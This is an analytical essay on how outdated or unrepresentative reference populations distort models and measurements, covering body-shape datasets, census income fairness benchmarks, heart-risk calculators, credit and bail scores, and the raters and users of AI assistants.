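In *BEDLAM2.0*, Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a different gap without a new survey. They note that most people in CAESAR have a BMI under 30, so they generated 1,615 SMPL-X bodies with BMIs from 18 to 41 and used the heavy ones more often than they occur in the survey.

BEDLAM's 111 virtual outfits came in a single size that did not fit heavy bodies, so those bodies had clothing patterns painted directly onto their skin. The pictures therefore showed heavy people only in what looked like tight clothes, and a program trained on them got little practice at judging heavy people's shape under loose clothes. For the new version, a designer remade 50 outfits in ten sizes, from XS to 6XL.

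A program trained on BEDLAM2.0 had an 18.6% lower error in body shape than one trained on BEDLAM. Training on both collections lowered the error by only 15.9%, so adding the older images to BEDLAM2.0 made the program slightly worse.

The improvement cannot all be credited to resampling, though, because BEDLAM2.0 also has new clothes, hair, shoes, scenes and cameras, and Tesch and colleagues did not report the effect of the body mix alone. They also measured shape on BEDLAM2.0's own test set, which favours a program trained on similar pictures. They had good reason to, since the usual tests with real photographs contain too little variety in body shape to reveal an improvement.

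Resampling makes heavy bodies more common, but the model's heavy body shapes still come from the few heavy people in CAESAR. If those volunteers carried their weight differently from heavy people today, BEDLAM2.0 would reproduce the outdated shapes more often. Tesch and colleagues acknowledge that the collection still lacks children, amputees and people with conditions such as scoliosis, and reweighting CAESAR could not supply them.

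### An income cut-off from 1994

Census records allow a more direct test of time and place, because the government asks a fresh sample of people much the same questions every year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) began with UCI Adult, a file describing 48,842 Americans. The task is to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Researchers had used the file in more than 300 papers on whether algorithms treat groups fairly.

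The documentation for UCI Adult gives its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several things. Ding and colleagues matched the columns one at a time and traced the data to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They then rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 people. It includes actual incomes, which UCI Adult had reduced to above or below a cut-off, so they could test the effect of a different cut-off.

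In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for Americans overall, the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A program that answered "below $50,000" for everyone would therefore have been right about 76% of the time overall and 89% of the time for women. A standard model trained on the census extract scored 85% overall and 92.7% for women. Although its accuracy was higher for women, the model beat the constant answer by less than 4 points for them, compared with about 9 points overall.

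Ding and colleagues moved the income cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model each time. They measured how far each model fell short of two fairness criteria. *Demographic parity* requires the model to predict a high income equally often for each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to identify the same share of each group's actual high earners. Accuracy and both measures of unfairness changed substantially with the cut-off, although the people in the file were the same.

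The cut-off also affected how well the remedies worked. Making a model satisfy either requirement reduced its accuracy much more when the cut-off was near $25,000, close to the median income of $26,000, than when it was near $50,000. A researcher who tested a remedy on UCI Adult would therefore have underestimated how much accuracy it loses in decisions about people with ordinary incomes. With one remedy for demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people had incomes above the cut-off that the margins of error made the remedies hard to compare.

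As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built new prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger census survey. They kept $50,000 as the main income cut-off so that the new task could stand in for the old one, and provided versions with other cut-offs. In the 2018 data, always predicting an income of $50,000 or less is right 63.1% of the time. More than a third of the people in the file therefore earned above the cut-off, compared with roughly a quarter of Americans in 1994. The comparison is rough because the new file leaves out people who earned almost nothing.

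### Newer records

Ding and colleagues use their data to question the common advice to collect more and newer records. They trained the same type of model on the 1994 and 2018 files and compared the share of actual high earners it identified:

| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the file | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| White high earners identified | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Black high earners identified | 46.5% | 51.7% |
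| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The gap grew even though the new file was 32 times larger and 24 years more recent. Ding and colleagues attribute such gaps to persistent inequality in the population, which new records will reflect as faithfully as old ones. They contrast this with face recognition, where every picture has a right answer that a good enough program could find. Nobody can predict income perfectly from age, education and occupation, so some errors will remain however much data there is, and they may be more common for some groups than others.

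The argument is sound, but the table is weak evidence for it. Both files use a cut-off of $50,000, which ranked much higher among incomes in 1994 than in 2018, and Ding and colleagues had just shown that measures of unfairness depend on the cut-off. The gap could have grown because of this change in rank. The apparent fall in accuracy is misleading for the same reason. The 1994 model was about 10 points more accurate than always giving the same answer, and the 2018 model was almost 18 points more accurate. Setting the cut-off at the same percentile in both years would have made the comparison fairer.

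### Other years and other states

In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on data from the same survey for each year to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the violation of demographic parity stayed essentially constant. Models they had corrected for demographic parity using the 2014 data remained as fair in the later years.

Fairness seems to age better than accuracy partly because of how the two are defined. Demographic parity depends only on what the model predicts for each group, not on whether the predictions are right. For example, a worker might have earned $48,000 in 2014, and a worker with the same job, age and education $52,000 in 2018. The model predicts an income below $50,000 for both. The second prediction is wrong, so accuracy falls, but the count of predictions for each group is unchanged. Rising wages can therefore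 make the model less accurate without affecting demographic parity. Ding and colleagues report similar results for other measures of fairness, so this may not be the whole explanation. The model also violated demographic parity throughout, and four years is a short time compared with the age of UCI Adult.

Moving between states had a larger and less predictable effect. Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on the other 49. Both accuracy and fairness could go up or down, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state could violate it in another. Even when they trained and tested within a single state, the remedies varied in effect. One reduced the parity violation by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

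For predicting income, a developer might do better with four-year-old records from the right state than with new records from a different one. The year is easy to check, so a developer may give it too much weight relative to the state.

Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The national model was right 81.7% of the time and the state models 82.8%, even though each state model learned from only a small part of the data. The state models also had a slightly smaller gap between white and Black people in how often they predicted high incomes, at 16.9 percentage points compared with 17.7.

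## Heart-risk, credit and bail scores observed in use

In clinics, banks and courts, people act on predictions, and their actions can change what happens next, whereas predicting people's incomes from census records for research doesn't change those incomes. If a doctor sees a high risk of a heart attack and prescribes a drug, the patient may never have the heart attack. Records from use can show that predictions were wrong, but they are much less useful for finding out why.

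### The people behind the heart-risk calculator

American doctors use a calculator to help decide which patients without heart disease should take statins, which lower cholesterol. *2013 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Assessment of Cardiovascular Risk* (Goff, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which remained the recommended calculator until March 2026. The equations estimate a person's chance of a first heart attack or stroke, or of death from coronary heart disease, within ten years.

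*Assessing Cardiovascular Risk* (2013), a report from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes the reference population as 24,626 people aged 40 to 79, of whom 83% were white and the rest Black. They had joined long-running studies of heart disease, the best known in Framingham, Massachusetts. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* dates these cohorts from the late 1960s to the early 1990s. Fewer than 3% of participants took statins, which were just coming into use.

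The calculator first adds up a score from the patient's age, cholesterol, blood pressure and other facts, each with its own weight. It then computes

risk = 1 − S^exp(score − average score)

S is the proportion of people with an average score who went ten years without a heart attack or stroke, as estimated from the old cohorts. For white men it is 0.9144. A 55-year-old white man with fairly ordinary cholesterol and blood pressure, who does not smoke or have diabetes, scores 60.69, compared with an average of 61.18. His risk is therefore 1 − 0.9144^exp(−0.49), or 5.3%.

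If heart attacks become rarer at every score, the old S is too low and every prediction is too high. The calculator still ranks patients correctly, so a test of ranking would not reveal the problem.

The working group behind the equations knew its data were not ideal. It wanted a current population that resembled the whole country but had received hardly any new treatment during the study, because doctors need to know a patient's risk without treatment. No such population existed, because by the time researchers have followed a current group of Americans for ten years, many of them have started treatment.

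### Predictions and events

NHLBI also reports how the equations performed on other people. Adding up its figures for Black and white men and women gives these totals:

| People | Number | Events predicted | Events observed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The equations' own data | 24,626 | 2,285 | 2,281 | 0% |
| Later examinations from the same studies | 13,652 | 1,643 | 1,253 | 31% |
| MESA, a study in six US communities | 4,234 | 277 | 167 | 66% |
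| REGARDS, a national study of stroke | 18,675 | 654 | 517 | 27% |

The second row is the most informative about age because it comes from some of the same studies, 8 to 20 years later. The researchers had already recruited these participants, so a new way of choosing volunteers cannot explain the excess. But people who were still attending examinations and still had no heart disease were probably healthier than others their age.

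In *An Analysis of Calibration and Discrimination Among Multiple Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, DeFilippis, Young and colleagues (2015) followed 4,227 MESA participants for about ten years. The equations predicted 86% more events than occurred in men and 67% more in women. The 2013 guideline recommended drug treatment from a predicted risk of 7.5%, but only 3% of the men with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 10% had an event.

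### Why were the predictions too high?

Missed events can explain only a small part of the excess. DeFilippis and colleagues checked the hospital bills of the 3,175 participants who appeared in the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They found 16 possible events that MESA had missed, besides the 160 it had recorded. MESA would have had to miss 46% of the events in men to account for an excess of 86%.

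Healthy volunteers better explain the overestimation in MESA, whose participants NHLBI calls a particularly low-risk group. But the Veterans Affairs study found that the equations also overestimated risk among patients in ordinary care, so healthy volunteers cannot be the whole explanation. Re-estimating the weights on those patients improved the predictions.

The effect of treatment is harder to assess. More than 15% of the people in MESA took cholesterol drugs at the start. Excluding them improved the predictions only modestly, but NHLBI's working group, which ran that analysis, had no information on who started treatment later. DeFilippis and colleagues did, and separately analyzed participants who had taken no aspirin, cholesterol drugs or blood pressure drugs and had no artery procedures. The excess was larger in this group. This may not rule out treatment as an explanation, because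 people who go ten years without any of these are often those whose doctors see least reason to treat them. They could have had few events because they were healthier than their scores suggested.

Heart disease had also become less common. In the communities of one of the original studies, rates of heart attack and coronary death were fairly stable from 1987 to 1996 and then fell until 2008. NHLBI mentions smoking bans and better treatment as possible causes. According to MDedge's *Framingham based scores greatly overstate cardiovascular disease risk*, DeFilippis and colleagues suspected that the meaning of a risk factor can also change, and gave smoking as an example, which the calculators record only as yes or no. If smokers in the old cohorts smoked more cigarettes a day than smokers do now, the old weight for smoking is too high.

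Smoking, treatment and diagnosis all changed over the same decades, so researchers cannot separate their effects using records of predictions and events. NHLBI's working group wrote that the reasons for the overestimate were unknown. Falling disease rates seem the most likely main cause, since they would affect both volunteers and ordinary patients, but treatment caused some of that decline.

### The replacement equations

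The American Heart Association introduced a new set of equations, PREVENT, in 2023. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* gives reasons for the change, including less smoking, lower blood fats and wider use of blood pressure drugs. The developers added kidney function as an input and removed race. They built the equations from 25 datasets covering more than 3 million adults between 1992 and 2017, and tested them on more than 3 million others from 21 further datasets.

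The slope of observed against predicted risk in the test data is 1 if the two rise at the same rate. The median slope was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men. Slopes varied a good deal between datasets, and for women a quarter of the datasets had a slope below 0.81, so equations that are right on average can still be wrong for a particular hospital. The average follow-up was only 4.8 years, which is short for a ten-year prediction.

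*External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested PREVENT on a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. PREVENT ranked people by risk better than the old equations did, and its predicted percentages were closer to the observed rates. The test covered only deaths, but doctors also prescribe statins to prevent nonfatal heart attacks and strokes.

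### Ten years at Kaiser Permanente

The best recent evidence from routine care comes from Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*. They followed 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system, from 2013 to 2023. None had diabetes or known heart disease, and none had filled a statin prescription in the previous two years. These are the results for patients with a predicted risk between 7.5% and 10%:

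| Equations | Average prediction | Observed, all patients | Observed, never took a statin | Observed, took a statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Cohort | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |

The two rows describe different patients because the equations place different people in this range. Across all patients, PREVENT was nearly right, while the old equations predicted almost twice the true risk. PREVENT greatly underestimated risk among patients who never took a statin, for whom the old equations were nearly right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the old equations better estimate a patient's risk without statins, and that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone may treat too few people.

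The way patients were divided into statin users and non-users makes this conclusion doubtful. A patient counted as a user after filling one prescription before follow-up ended, and for some patients it ended with a heart attack. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill a prescription beforehand, and so usually counted as a non-user.

This can create a large difference even if the drug does nothing. Suppose that 1% of people have a heart attack each year, and that at the end of each year 7% of those who have had neither a heart attack nor the drug start taking it. After ten years, about half the people have taken the drug. Of these, 5% have had a heart attack, compared with 14% of those who never took it. The gap in the Kaiser data is about as large. Doctors probably gave statins to the patients who worried them most, which would have the opposite effect. Lee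 and colleagues do mention that the drug was not assigned at random.

In one analysis, DeFilippis and colleagues avoided the timing problem by following people only until they started a cholesterol drug or had an artery procedure. The old equations still predicted too many events, by an even wider margin.

Statins probably cannot account for the whole overestimate at Kaiser. If every patient in the first row had taken a drug that cut their risk by a third from the first day, the predicted 8.7% would have fallen to 5.8%, still above the observed 4.5%. In fact, only 11% of the statin users in the study had the drug more than 80% of the time.

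The disagreement is partly about what the equations should predict. PREVENT seems to describe fairly well what happens to Americans under current care. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants to know what will happen without one, so a perfect match with today's event rates is a sign that the prediction is too low. It is unclear how much too low, because of how Lee and colleagues identified untreated patients.

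### A new estimate and a new cut-off

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted PREVENT in a joint guideline on 13 March 2026. According to Guideline Central's summary of the guideline, *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), the new estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than the old ones for the same patient. The committee also lowered the treatment cut-offs. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* states that doctors should now start treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% and may reasonably start from 3%, after a discussion with the patient.

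epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) misleadingly describes the new 3% cut-off as roughly equivalent to the old 7.5%. A patient whose estimate drops by 40% to 50% and ends at 3% started at 5% to 6%. Guideline Central accordingly pairs 3% with the old 5%, the level at which doctors could already consider a statin. The cut-off for the stronger recommendation was 7.5% and is now 5%. A new estimate of 5% likewise corresponds to an old one of about 8% to 10%, so this cut-off has become slightly stricter even though the number is lower.

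Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, calculated the effect on the country from health surveys of 24,199 adults. They counted everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one:

| Change to the stronger recommendation | Effect on the number of adults |
|---|---|
| New equations, cut-off kept at 7.5% | −10.4 million |
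| Cut-off then lowered to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Both | −3.0 million |

Updating the reference population alone would have removed 10.4 million people. Lowering the cut-off restored most of that number. One reason given in Guideline Central's summary is that the new 3% cut-off selects about as many adults as the old 5% did. Another is that in clinical trials the benefits of statins outweighed the harms once the event rate reached 3%. The second reason concerns patients' health, but the first would keep about the same number of people on the drug even if the old number was wrong.

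A new cut-off can restore the total number of people covered, but some of them will be different people. Under the stronger recommendation, the number falls by 3.5 million among men and rises by 0.6 million among women. The share of Black adults covered falls by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for white adults. Diao and colleagues think this is probably because the old equations assigned Black patients a higher risk and PREVENT does not use race. This worries them because Black Americans still die of heart disease more often. The new equations also apply to people aged 76 to 79, which adds 2.1 million people, while the number aged 40 to 75 falls by 5.3 million.

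The weaker recommendation instead raises the total number of people who qualify by 20.8 million, from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, or 59% of adults aged 30 to 79, even though the new risk estimates are lower. Most of the increase comes from a new criterion, under which doctors can reasonably offer a statin to people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%.

PREVENT's developers had data from 1992 to 2017 and followed people for under five years on average, so they can have followed very few people, if any, for thirty years. To make thirty-year estimates, they had to combine data from people of different ages. A prediction for a woman of 40 therefore assumes that in her sixties she will resemble women who were in their sixties when the data were collected. Diao and colleagues could not check these predictions because their surveys had no thirty-year outcomes.

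### Bank loans in the 1990s

Banks have had to deal with changes in their customers for decades. In 2006, Hand called such changes *population drift* and argued that they can cancel the advantage of a more complex model.

Hand starts by showing that this advantage is often small. On the Pima diabetes data, always giving the more common answer is wrong 35.0% of the time, a simple linear formula is wrong 22.1% of the time, and the best method he could find is wrong 19.8% of the time. The simple formula therefore achieves 85% of the best method's improvement, the lowest figure among ten datasets he chose at random. The remaining improvement depends on finer details of the old data, which Hand thinks are less likely to last than the broad pattern.

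He tested this on 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. A rule built on data from just before that period made more mistakes as time passed. He then trained a linear formula and a more complex decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, and applied both to later customers. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. By then, the bank would only just have learned how all the training loans had turned out, so it could not have used the tree while the tree was clearly better.

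This evidence comes from one bank and one kind of tree, and the tree lost its lead over the formula but did not become worse than it. The records also do not show why the rule's performance declined. The applicants may have changed, or similar applicants may have repaid differently as the economy changed. The bank may also have changed its advertising or its standards for accepting applicants.

The heart calculators partly support Hand's argument. At Kaiser, the old equations ranked patients as well as PREVENT did, with scores of 0.725 and 0.723 on a measure much like the AUC. Older people and smokers still had more heart attacks, as they had in the old cohorts. But the old equations' simplicity did not keep their percentages right. A lender or doctor who only needs to rank people can use an old simple formula for longer than one who compares each prediction with a fixed cut-off.

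Hand also notes that a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its repayment data cover only those it accepted.

### Bail scores after a reform

Court data have the same gap, because a defendant jailed until trial has no chance to miss a hearing. Many American courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear or be arrested again if released. Koepke and Robinson (2018) argue in *Danger Ahead* that these scores make "zombie predictions". Developers trained the scores on cases from before recent bail reforms, so they don't account for newer measures that reduce the risk, such as text-message reminders of court dates. The scores may therefore overstate how dangerous or unreliable defendants now are.

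This resembles the heart calculator case, where treatment also lowered the risk, but the remedy is different. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin wants the risk without it, but a judge deciding on release should want the risk with the reminders included, if the court will send them anyway. An overestimate that is defensible in the clinic could lead a judge to jail someone needlessly.

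One reply is that reforms also change who is released. Suppose a court used to release 600 of every 1,000 defendants with a certain score, and 60 of them, or 10%, missed a hearing. After a reform, it releases 900 and sends them reminders. The 300 additional people are less reliable, and without reminders 75 of them would miss a hearing, making 135 in all. Reminders prevent a third of these, which leaves 90 out of 900, or 10% again.

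A court that compared predictions with outcomes would find this score as accurate as ever, even though reminders had made every group of defendants more likely to appear for their hearings. The score would look too high if there had been fewer additional releases, and too low if the reminders had been weaker. To measure the reminders' effect, the court would have to send them to only some defendants, chosen at random.

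## Surveys of who rates AI assistants and who uses them

Unlike loans, AI assistants' answers seldom have recorded outcomes, so researchers have compared the people who rate the answers with the people who receive them. The two groups clearly differ, but it is much harder to tell whether users get worse answers as a result.

### InstructGPT's forty contractors

OpenAI gave an unusually detailed account of the raters behind InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes about 40 contractors the company hired through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, over 96% of them in English. In most cases, only one contractor judged each comparison.

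Nineteen of the 40 contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Fourteen were under 35, one was over 54 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. Of the 18 who gave a nationality, four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American. The survey is only limited evidence that none of the 40 was 65 or older, because if two had been, a random sample of 19 would have included neither about a quarter of the time.

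OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were training the model on their own preferences as well as the contractors'. OpenAI chose contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better, and the researchers wrote the contractors' instructions.

The InstructGPT researchers checked in two ways whether their results depended on the particular raters they had hired. First, they hired more workers, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These workers also greatly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from. Second, the researchers split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the people whose choices they were trained on. Guessing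 would get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing.

This is good evidence that the model had not just memorised a few people's quirks, but all the raters came from the same two companies. The Los Alamos team's check on 200 men had the same weakness, since it could not reveal a mismatch among women.

OpenAI's raters had already changed by then. The labelers for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be white and American.

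### Language models and opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. It compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it, both among all respondents and within each of 60 groups. A score of 1 means a perfect match. For example, half of a group might choose the first of four answers ordered from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the other half the second. A model that puts all its probability on the first answer would then score 0.83, and one that puts it all on the fourth would score 0.17.

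They concluded that OpenAI's models shifted towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans after training on human feedback. These are some of the scores for two models:

| Group | davinci (internet text only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

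The second model matches rich people better than poor people, while the first does the reverse. But the second model matches every group in the table less well than the first does, including the groups it is supposed to have moved towards. This is probably because it typically put more than 99% probability on one answer, and real liberals do not all give the same answer.

Santurkar and colleagues point out that the favoured groups resemble the InstructGPT contractors. They also warn against inferring who rated answers for OpenAI's commercial models, because OpenAI had not published that information. The resemblance is also only partial, since OpenAI's survey covered age and education but not income or politics, and few of its respondents were American.

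All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Some had learned only from internet text, without any raters, so a lack of older raters cannot fully explain the mismatch.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern when it put 493 of the poll questions to seven open reward models. The models best matched less-educated people from the American South. They mostly ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be an identical order. For education, the correlation was only 0.42, so that part of the finding is less secure.

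The difference may exist because the reward models still reflect opinions in the internet text they were first trained on. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained without human feedback also matched poorer Americans best, and Christian and colleagues traced differences in reward models' values back to the original language models. Elle's result also relies on data older than its publication date suggests, since the seven reward models come from 2023 and the polls include Joe Biden's approval rating as president.

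The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of group. On questions from PRISM, an international collection, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Some of this range may be an effect of the method. Elle converts rewards into percentages with the exponential function, so a difference of 0.4 between two answers becomes a 60–40 split, and a difference of 4 becomes 98–2. A model that uses larger numbers will therefore look more certain and match a divided public less well, even if it ranks every answer the same way.

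More recent work looks at who is asking. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored the same answer twice, changing only the race or sex mentioned in the request. A current reward model gave higher scores when the request mentioned a white person or a man. This alone does not give anyone a worse answer, because training depends only on how scores differ between answers to the same request. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the version of the request it was scoring, which rewards an assistant for tailoring its answers to race or sex.

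### A wider panel

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has a much broader set of raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models in November and December 2023. They asked each person to start six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

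Kirk and colleagues matched the British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Each of those samples needed at least 300 people, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world. All participants spoke English and did paid online work, and the sample as a whole was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b rose seven places when only ratings from people in Africa counted, and palm-2 fell four places among Americans. However, random samples of 100 people also gave very different rankings, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

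Kirk and colleagues tested how well small panels choose a model for a wider population. They drew panels at random, picked the model each panel rated highest, and checked how the population had rated it. Larger panels tended to choose models that the population rated higher. In the American sample, panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than panels of 100 people of both sexes.

Panels of 100 white Americans chose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels did, but worse models for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would therefore have preferred the less representative panel.

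No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others.

### Answers that raters never see

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only from the answers it is shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this limit at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples matched to each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For many requests, one answer reflected traditional values, another reflected secular values, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default output of Meta's Llama model. Other requests contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security, which the researchers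 call "survival" values.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, almost every model's average was on the secular and self-expressive side, while by their count only 41% of people's averages were.

The 41% figure is probably too low. It excludes every choice of the default Llama answer, and the people who made those choices liked what a current model wrote. It is also based on comparing noisy averages for people with steadier ones for models. If the requests were evenly divided between the two kinds of values, each person's average on one scale came from only about seven choices. The averages of people who picked at random would then vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

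A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. For each request in PRISM, they had GPT-4o choose whichever answer better fitted a given set of values. They then fine-tuned Llama models on those choices and tested whether the tuned models expressed those values more than the originals did. With PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models, the tuned models won little more than half the comparisons. They won about 70% to 90% when a single model wrote four deliberately different answers to each request.

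The judge was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the answers. A developer who recruits new raters but shows them the usual answers may learn little about what those raters want.

Zhang and colleagues used the second method to build an open dataset, Community Alignment. Here it is beside PRISM and HH, an older collection from Anthropic:

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English |
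|---|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

The average HH rater supplied almost 1,500 comparisons, so one person's habits could affect a noticeable part of the data. Community Alignment spreads the work across more raters, but only 2,215 of them are in the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. These public research datasets do not show who rates answers for commercial assistants today.

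### ChatGPT's users since 2022

The main study of ChatGPT's early users is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, it used 1.58 million messages sent by adults on consumer plans between May 2024 and July 2025, with gender inferred from first names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users with a recognisably masculine or feminine name, the share with a feminine one rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. Gizmodo puts the masculine share in 2022 at about 80%.

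An old reference population can become more representative if the users change to resemble it, as has happened with gender among ChatGPT's users. Eight of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave their gender were women, a far larger share than among ChatGPT's first users and fairly close to the share among its users now.

Age has gone the other way. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these percentages of American adults who ever use ChatGPT:

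| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

In 2023, young adults were about eight times as likely as people over 65 to use it, but by February 2026 they were only about three times as likely. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may account for some of the last year's rise, but the gap had already narrowed under the old wording.

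People also use chatbots more often now. Among PRISM participants who reported how often they used language models, only 7% used them every day in late 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but many of PRISM's ratings came from people with little experience with language models.

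OpenAI's figures cover more of the world. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 still sent most of the messages, though older users' share was growing. *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 had risen in almost every country within a year, and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. These figures count messages rather than people, and include only users who told OpenAI their age.

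The change varies by country. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* finds that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India, and that men still outnumber women, judging by names. Replacing a young panel of raters with an older one would match users in France better but might match users in India worse.

Language may be the largest difference from 2022. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, the number of users has grown fastest proportionally in Africa and Asia, partly because there were few users there at first.

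People's reasons for using an assistant have changed too. About 45% of the prompts that OpenAI sorted by type for InstructGPT asked the model to write something new. These prompts came mostly from customers trying an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. By 2026, more than a billion people used ChatGPT, and outside work they mostly asked for information. Images or other media, which the InstructGPT contractors never had to judge, were involved in 7.8% of all messages.

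### The user in written rules

Written instructions can also contain assumptions about users. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors that "football" need not mean American football and that "the president" might not be the American one, so it evidently expected users from other countries. But in borderline cases, it told contractors to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This rule substituted the contractor's preferences for the user's, so a 25-year-old graduate who followed it carefully would still choose answers that suit people of that age and education.

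OpenAI now publishes a longer document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The first version appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision the following February. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company changes the document as it learns more about what users prefer and need. A written rule is easier to revise than a reward model because anyone can read it and point to the sentence they object to.

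OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked over 1,000 people around the world how models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts agreement at 80% and mentions new guidance on political content.

High overall agreement can hide a group that mostly disagrees. If 900 of 1,000 people agreed with the rules 85% of the time and the other 100 agreed only 35% of the time, overall agreement would still be 80%. OpenAI could find such a group only by measuring agreement separately in each part of the sample, but a thousand people from more than 50 countries would average only about 20 per country.

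### Do newcomers get worse answers?

InstructGPT's raters differed from today's users in age and language, and the user population has changed considerably since 2022. The claim that newer users get worse answers is an inference from these facts. No published study appears to have tracked how well a single deployed assistant suited its users as they changed. Most of the models in the comparisons above are several generations old, so their scores cannot show how well current models suit anyone.

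The closest evidence, from *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), concerns individuals. Researchers collected moral judgements from the same people over several sessions and trained a separate model on each person's early answers. In three of the four settings tested, the models made more mistakes on later answers for some participants. This supports the idea that preference data can go out of date, but the study does not show what happens when new people arrive, because it followed the same group throughout.

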